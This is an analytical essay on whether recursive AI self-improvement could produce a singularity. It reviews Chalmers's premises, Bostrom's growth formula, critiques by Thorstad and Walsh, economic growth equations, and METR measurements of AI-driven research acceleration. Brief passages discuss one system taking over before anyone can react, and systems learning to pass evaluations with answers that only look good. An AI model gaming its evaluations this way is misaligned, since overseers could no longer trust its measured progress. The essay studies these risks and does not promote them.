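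The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the only question that matters is whether the book is right about what happens if the companies succeed. That matters a great deal, but so does whether they will succeed, which is partly up to the people making the forecasts. Suppose the book's conditional has a probability of 95 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by current methods, the risk of everyone dying that way is 76 percent. If a treaty cut that chance to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 9.5 percent without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous superintelligence is. Harms objects when people who expect a ban cite their low overall estimate as grounds for calm, because someone still has to persuade governments to stop the research.

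## Which premises does the argument for a singularity need?

I. J. Good argued from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. In 2010, Chalmers split the same reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. The best criticism since then has focused on the assumption that a more intelligent machine can always design a successor that improves on it by a similar amount.

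### From AGI to superintelligence in three steps

Put in the terms used so far, the argument is:

1. There will be AGI before long.
2. If there is AGI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters", roughly "if nothing stops it", to every line of the argument. He calls the three stages AI, AI+ and AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI by 2040 would be surprising, but more likely than not before 2100. Someone could accept every line and still expect each step to take thirty years, which would be too slow to call an explosion.

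Chalmers bases the claim that there will be AGI mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. In a reply to his critics, he guessed that scientists would be able to simulate brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the brain's overall structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He also argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. He later gave this argument less weight, partly because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky.

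The step from AGI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the method Chalmers relies on for AGI, may have the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But he expects emulated brains to help people find an extendible method, such as machine learning.

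In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that machine learning would extend so easily. He objected that progress in learning algorithms had been neither rapid nor easy, and that algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task that no adjustment can raise. This was reasonable in 2016, but later progress counts against it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, mostly through many small improvements. It adds that a company with a human-level system could eventually run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. Together, the copies would get far more done than any human, even if no copy were especially clever.

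They also describe a possible obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, however many it read. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can find new results, but they are weaker evidence that these systems can invent the concepts a new science needs.

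### What "absent defeaters" covers

A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Machines might also decline to build successors because they realised this was against their own interests.

Chalmers's paper defines defeaters narrowly, as things that keep intelligent systems from using an ability they have. If people try to build something more intelligent than themselves and fail because the problem is beyond them, they never had the ability, so there is no defeater and the premise is false. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, read the clause more broadly. In a critical piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explained it as "absent anything that may get in the way of any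 of the above". On that reading, the argument would show only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, which is trivially true.

The "absent defeaters" clause lets Chalmers argue about what people and AI systems will be able to do without forecasting wars and treaties, but it also means his conclusion is not a forecast. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines don't want to take the next step or actively prevent it, so the clause sets aside the obstacle he considers most serious. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the argument but gives defeaters a 50 percent chance should put the chance of superintelligence by this route at 45 percent.

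How likely people are to stop developing advanced AI depends on politics. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent it, because a foreign power might then build it first. Vinge had given much the same reason for thinking a singularity will happen if it can.

Resource shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers admits that they could count either as defeaters or as signs that the ability was never there. If every shortage is a defeater, critics who point to limits on energy or chips do not contradict him. But his conclusion then becomes much less informative, because most self-reinforcing processes eventually run short of something.

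### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. Suppose people build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. If returns diminish, it may manage an improvement of only 5 percent, and its successor only 2.5 percent. With human intelligence set at 100, the two cases look like this:

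| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If the gains are steady, the systems pass a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation, but if the gain halves with each generation, they never reach 122.

Even steady gains don't amount to an explosion unless the generations also come quickly. Forty-nine generations take 98 years at two years each, but about eight years at two months each. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from August 2026, proves that no amount of growth per generation can produce a finite-time singularity unless the generations shorten fast enough. To fill this gap, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. Faster hardware would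 speed up their thinking, but not the building of a chip factory.

The meaning of "10 percent more intelligent" is also unclear. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitions. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence, in which a particular ability, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. This version is easier to test, but it predicts an explosion only in that ability unless others improve along with it.

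Chalmers reports that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parallel to Good's argument, which shows how much depends on the thesis. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". People have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. This is probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because human brains limit how far any such improvement could go. Chalmers can reply that designing AI is different, but he needs facts about AI to support this, because the two arguments have the same form.

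His own evidence is brief. He says that a 10 percent gain in intelligence is likely to bring breakthroughs that lead to an even larger gain next time. His one example is that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the thesis could have been true then and false later.

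The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Thorstad is right about all this, which leaves the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers knew the thesis needed more work. He later wrote that his argument might depend largely on such questions, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the thesis.

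### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of progress with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a hundred engineers work on the system and each unit takes fifty engineer-years, the system gains two units a year.

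The formula is true by definition, like "speed equals distance divided by time". It becomes interesting once the system contributes to its own design. If the system does all the design work, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, a system that is twice as intelligent then improves twice as fast. This is exponential growth, and it could be quite slow. But if recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. This is hyperbolic growth, which ends in a finite-time singularity. In the example Thorstad takes from the book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its initial level shortly before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

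Bostrom gives several reasons why improvement might be easy around the human level. The first brain emulation would probably be crude, so engineers could quickly simplify it and make it faster. A system that had learned from a small database could then learn from the whole Library of Congress. A system's owners could buy more hardware. One clever idea might be enough to make the system superintelligent, or its general reasoning might become good enough for it to start improving itself.

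Thorstad accepts that the emulation, the library and the hardware are plausible sources of improvement, but not that they would sustain improvement all the way to superintelligence. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This slightly understates the library's value, since no person can read it all, and language models did improve a great deal by reading more than anyone could. But that improvement took several years and several generations of models. Thorstad also says that Bostrom describes the clever idea and the sudden turn to self-improvement without giving evidence that they are likely.

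Bostrom argues from history that recalcitrance would fall. He asks readers to suppose that a system's capability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Going from 1 unit of capability to 2 then takes the same effort as going from 2 to 4, so each unit gained in the second doubling takes half as much effort. Thorstad replies that neither assumption fits the history, because the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make a system twice as intelligent.

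### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and improve quickly for a while. He rejects the claim that their growth will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Other quantities have accelerated and then slowed down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed. Besides the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, Thorstad gives four reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too.

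Thorstad's best-documented reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

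Genewein and colleagues agree that AI research will probably get harder, but argue that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. Training eighteen times as many people is expensive and takes years. A company could have eighteen times as many copies of a program running within hours if it gave them priority over other work, and at recent rates of progress the same budget would pay for that many copies after little more than a year. They acknowledge that this argument applies only to the thinking part of research, because researchers of any kind still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

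The semiconductor figure is also less discouraging than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled only about four times. If research ability had grown as fast as transistor counts, it would have grown much faster than the effort needed. Thorstad's argument therefore also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

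To support this claim, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, people applied exponentially more computing power and got only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. They must also explain what sort of intelligence this is, and why more of it should make a machine better at designing machines.

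The point about hardware is good, but whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The data don't show whether points or odds are the better measure of intelligence. Chalmers and Walsh both saw that the choice of scale can make growth look explosive or ordinary, which affects evidence against a singularity as much as evidence for one. It would be more useful to measure how much faster AI research goes when better systems do it.

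Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit growth, because a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine hours of a ten-hour job become instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be a long experiment or the construction of a power station. This is a strong argument against growth without limit, but a much weaker one against a large burst of progress, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

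Physical limits similarly suggest that growth has to slow down eventually. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that engineers struggle to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But brains need very little power, so the limits for thinking machines may be a long way off, and Thorstad doesn't try to calculate where they are.

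His criticism is very effective against Bostrom's hyperbola and against the claim that proportionality holds indefinitely. It doesn't justify his further remark that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He shows that some forces slow growth, but not that they are stronger than the feedback from AI systems doing the research.

### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

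Walsh made six objections to a singularity but still predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published nearly the same objections a year before Walsh, so *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to his own earlier objections as well as Walsh's.

One objection is that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried training a dog for a thousand years, and that such a dog might learn to play decently. A better answer is that Chalmers is already assuming a human-level system at this stage, and a person with a thousand years to think would solve many problems that others can't.

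Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and accuses believers in a singularity of assuming that people are clever enough to start one. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. But this is also true of people who could never design an AI system. The argument depends on whether a system can do AI research, and average human intelligence is not a special threshold for that. Walsh is right that gaining this ability doesn't guarantee runaway improvement.

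One of the strongest objections, according to Walsh, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability. Neural networks learned to recognise speech, but that didn't help them to improve neural networks. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it assumes that a superintelligence already exists, and the dispute is about how to get one. Yampolskiy concedes that this objection is probably the strongest of the six.

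*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still draws this distinction, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea that recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, not merely its performance on tasks. But Walsh's evidence is now dated, because skill at ordinary tasks such as programming and running experiments can feed back into AI research. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have found faster methods of multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and have improved the circuits of chips in production. They still describe the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood, and think it might fizzle out quickly.

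On diminishing returns, Walsh observes that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times without ever doubling its intelligence. If it gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, the total never passes one. Yampolskiy answers with a different series. The sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

also has shrinking terms, but it grows past any limit. This shows that diminishing returns don't have to mean a ceiling. It doesn't show that there would be an explosion, because the series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Unless the improvements came faster and faster, a system that followed it would become superintelligent only after an absurdly long time.

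Walsh's remaining objections concern limits. The laws of physics constrain any machine, intelligence may have limits of its own, and no computer, however fast, can solve certain mathematical problems. Yampolskiy rightly replies that the limits may be too far away to matter and that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve unsolvable problems. He also suggests, much less plausibly, that the constants of physics may change.

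### A weaker claim that may be worrying enough

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the Rutgers philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply to sceptics and distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces less compelling objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also leave the strong version open, citing evidence that progress in machine learning could support strong growth and developing a mathematical model of when it would. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the labels differently. There, a weak singularity means only that machines become more intelligent than people, and a strong one means that their intelligence goes to infinity.

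A more modest claim could survive Thorstad's criticism. Suppose AI systems take over AI research, make ten years' progress in two, and then get stuck because ideas become harder to find and a bottleneck appears. Growth never comes near infinity, but governments and safety researchers have two years to do what they had expected to do in ten. Chalmers had a similar fallback position. He wrote that even if machines can't become much cleverer than people, one that could do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us.

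In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that, if AI fully automated AI research, the resulting explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from such automation could overcome diminishing returns. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but rapid changes that matter for safety as credible.

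A weaker hypothesis is nearly as worrying as a full singularity for some risks but not for others. Thorstad argues that without a full singularity, warnings of catastrophe need more support on three points. If superintelligence emerges slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so one system is less likely to dominate the world. Systems without extraordinary powers may be unable to destroy humanity, which is hard to do even with every existing nuclear weapon. And if the danger is far off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. These points weaken the case that one machine will take over before anyone can react. They do much less to address the concern that safety research will fall behind, because a short burst of progress would be enough to cause that. The point about later generations applies only if the burst is far off, and the weaker hypothesis doesn't imply that it is.

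The model also assumes that the number of AI researchers is proportional to the available computing power and that they have the same qualities as human researchers. Readers questioned this when Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter objected that a second copy of an AI system brings no new ideas, unlike a second person with a different background. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that the copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots.

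Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on the kind of work. A thousand Avas could quickly test a thousand variations of a known method, but they might all overlook the same better method. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far a group of identical language models can become more than the sum of its members.

### The premises and their support

The argument also needs skill at AI research to carry over to the other abilities that would make a singularity matter, such as science, business or war. This premise gets much less attention than growth rates. Chalmers calls it a substantive open question, but suspects that enough abilities will go together for an explosion to be interesting. His best reply to doubters is that a system doesn't need every ability itself if it can design other systems that have them.

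A person or program also has to be able to tell whether each new system is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and say it is unsolved. In mathematics, a program can check every proof, however clever the system that wrote it. Nobody has a comparable check for business strategy or judgement about which research is worth doing. If the tests reward answers that only look good, each generation may get better at passing them without getting better at anything else.

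In the table below, "unargued" means that Good's 1965 statement of the intelligence explosion takes the premise for granted.

| Premise | In Good's statement | Who has examined it since | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AGI | Argued for | Chalmers, and critics from Dreyfus to Landgrebe and Smith | Good |
| People can get from AGI to AI+ | Unargued, because Good starts with a machine that is already past the human level | Chalmers, Walsh, Genewein and colleagues | Fairly good, especially if many fast copies count |
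| Each gain in ability leads to another of similar size | Unargued | Chalmers, Bostrom, Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson | Disputed for the first few generations, thin after that |
| New generations arrive faster and faster | Unargued | Chalmers, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Plausible for software, thin for factories and experiments |
| No bottleneck or physical limit stops progress too early | Unargued | Thorstad, Yampolskiy, Genewein and colleagues | Fairly good for a short burst, thin for sustained growth |
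| Skill at AI research carries over to other abilities | True by definition, because the machine surpasses people at everything | Chalmers, briefly | Thin |
| Somebody can tell which systems are better | Unargued | Genewein and colleagues | Good in mathematics, thin elsewhere |
| Nobody stops the process, and no disaster does | Unargued, though Vinge later argued from competition | Chalmers, who then sets it aside | Thin, and partly up to us |

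## What growth conditions would produce a singularity, and what do measurements show?

Good assumed that each gain in machine intelligence would lead to another of similar size, and that the gains would come faster and faster. Economists have studied such rates of improvement in other industries for decades, and some now apply the same equations to AI research. With these equations, they can calculate how strong the feedback would have to be to produce a singularity. Current estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

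### The standard equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when the same computers can do twice as much AI work. The simplest equation for self-reinforcing growth is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the initial speed, and r measures how strongly the level of A affects the speed. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. If r is less than 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential.

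Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's example of programs that design their own computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so r is 2.

The value of r depends on two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones built into a model of innovation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but λ is usually smaller because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by about 30 percent each time A doubles.

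As long as people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems can do it equally well, L depends mostly on how many of them can run at once, which is proportional to the available computing power C multiplied by A. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so a finite-time singularity requires λ > β. The extra researchers that come with each improvement must outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

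Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 per year, so that exponential growth would double A every year. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.3, and A becomes infinite after

1 / (k × (r − 1)) = 1 / (0.693 × 0.3) ≈ 4.8 years.

If λ is only 0.4 and β is still 0.5, then r is 0.9, and there is no singularity.

| Years | A if r = 1.3 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.0 |
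| 2 | 6.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 380 | 16 | 12 |
| 4.5 | 9,400 | 23 | 15 |
| 10 | No value | 1,024 | 194 |

After one year, the three cases are almost the same. With only rough measurements of A, it would be hard to tell a process that fizzles out from one that is less than four years from a singularity.

Some papers use r for a different quantity, λ/β, which is 1.6 and 0.8 in these two examples. Both versions of r have a threshold of 1, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, and researchers can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

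### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the simple equation, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this isn't true of every equation. If dA/dt is A × log A instead of a power of A, then the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date.

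Only a narrow range of formulas behaves like this when improvement is continuous, but AI improves in steps. A person or system must design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below a week, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. If each generation brings a finite improvement, the total is also finite, however enormous.

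A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their total is finite. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total, like Yampolskiy's series, grows without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many fit into a finite period. The improvements can then get smaller with each generation, as long as their sum grows without limit.

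Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the agent's research ability. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over the slow human steps, then settle into a faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

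None of this makes the historical kind of singularity less likely, because that kind doesn't require infinite growth. But Ord's result makes a finite-time singularity hard to identify. If A grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, A would eventually exceed any exponential curve but stay finite at every date. Whether a process reaches infinity in finite time depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a few years can't show whether it will.

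### Von Foerster's doomsday

The best-known forecast of this type is von Foerster's model of world population. In 1960, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to estimates going back about two thousand years. They published it in the journal *Science* as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Their formula, with t as the year, was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

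This is the simple growth equation with r at about 2. N was supposed to become infinite on a Friday three weeks ago, but it did not.

The doomsday curve did surprisingly well for a long time. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. For 1990, thirty years after publication, it was still slightly too low, at 5.0 billion when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, more than three times the real figure.

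The problem was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. By 1990 the formula required the population to grow by 2.7 percent a year, but the actual rate was below 2 percent and had been falling since the 1960s. The curve depended on a feedback loop in which more people produce more inventions, which can feed more people. This loop weakened because families that became richer started having fewer children. There was no sign of this in the previous two thousand years of data, because extra food had mostly gone to feed extra people.

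Forecasts of AI research could fail in the same way. A smooth curve of AI capability is weak evidence of whether better AI will keep speeding up the research that produces it, so forecasters have to measure that effect separately.

### Several loops at once

Besides improving software, AI can speed up its own development by helping to design chips, as it already does, and by earning revenue that its owners can spend on more computers. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model these connections as a network in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the resulting condition. For each pair of inputs, a matrix records the percentage by which the growth of one speeds up when the other rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue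 is greater than 1.

A made-up example shows why the network matters. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software makes further software progress 0.7 percent faster and chip progress 0.4 percent faster, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips makes further chip progress 0.7 percent faster and software progress 0.4 percent faster. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, both speed up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, which corresponds to a largest eigenvalue of 1.1. An estimate for software alone can therefore miss an acceleration. The loops through chips and revenue are slower, though, because they require building factories.

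### Is computing power a bottleneck?

Researchers need computers for experiments, so a million AI researchers who shared one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by running smaller, better-chosen experiments. If σ is below 1, they can't do so for long, and computing power limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

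Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for a singularity at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed β. With a share of one half, the example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5 no longer produces a singularity, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 is less than 0.5. If σ is below 1, there is a singularity only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

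Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gave a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, computing power is not a bottleneck.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the best models. Leading models had grown so much that these experiments became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

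The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing that year for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not change the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

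### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

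The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty can be even greater for a single model near the limit of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

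Multiplying task length by the same factor can also increase difficulty by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early progress may have come from systems moving through this range, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

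METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that could run any experiment but couldn't tell which ones were worth running would still need a person to choose them.

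A time horizon does not measure A, λ or β. It could become infinite without a singularity because, as Ord observes, an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. Using time horizons in a growth model requires another assumption about how they relate to the share of research that AI can do.

### Has AI made research at Anthropic faster?

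The best attempt to measure the feedback directly is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

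The published measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The published range therefore mostly reflects the judgment of careful people who saw evidence that others can't see.

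From a doubling in the pace of overall progress, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour has sped up about 10 times. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power for training, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

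Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's role sounds more modest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers sorted this kind of work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The researchers published only the totals.

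If Claude did its 26 percent instantly but gave no other help, and staff spent all their time on the remaining 74 percent, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold effect on labour unless Claude also makes people much faster at the work they still lead. This is quite possible, since Claude can help with projects it doesn't lead, but the 26 percent doesn't measure that help.

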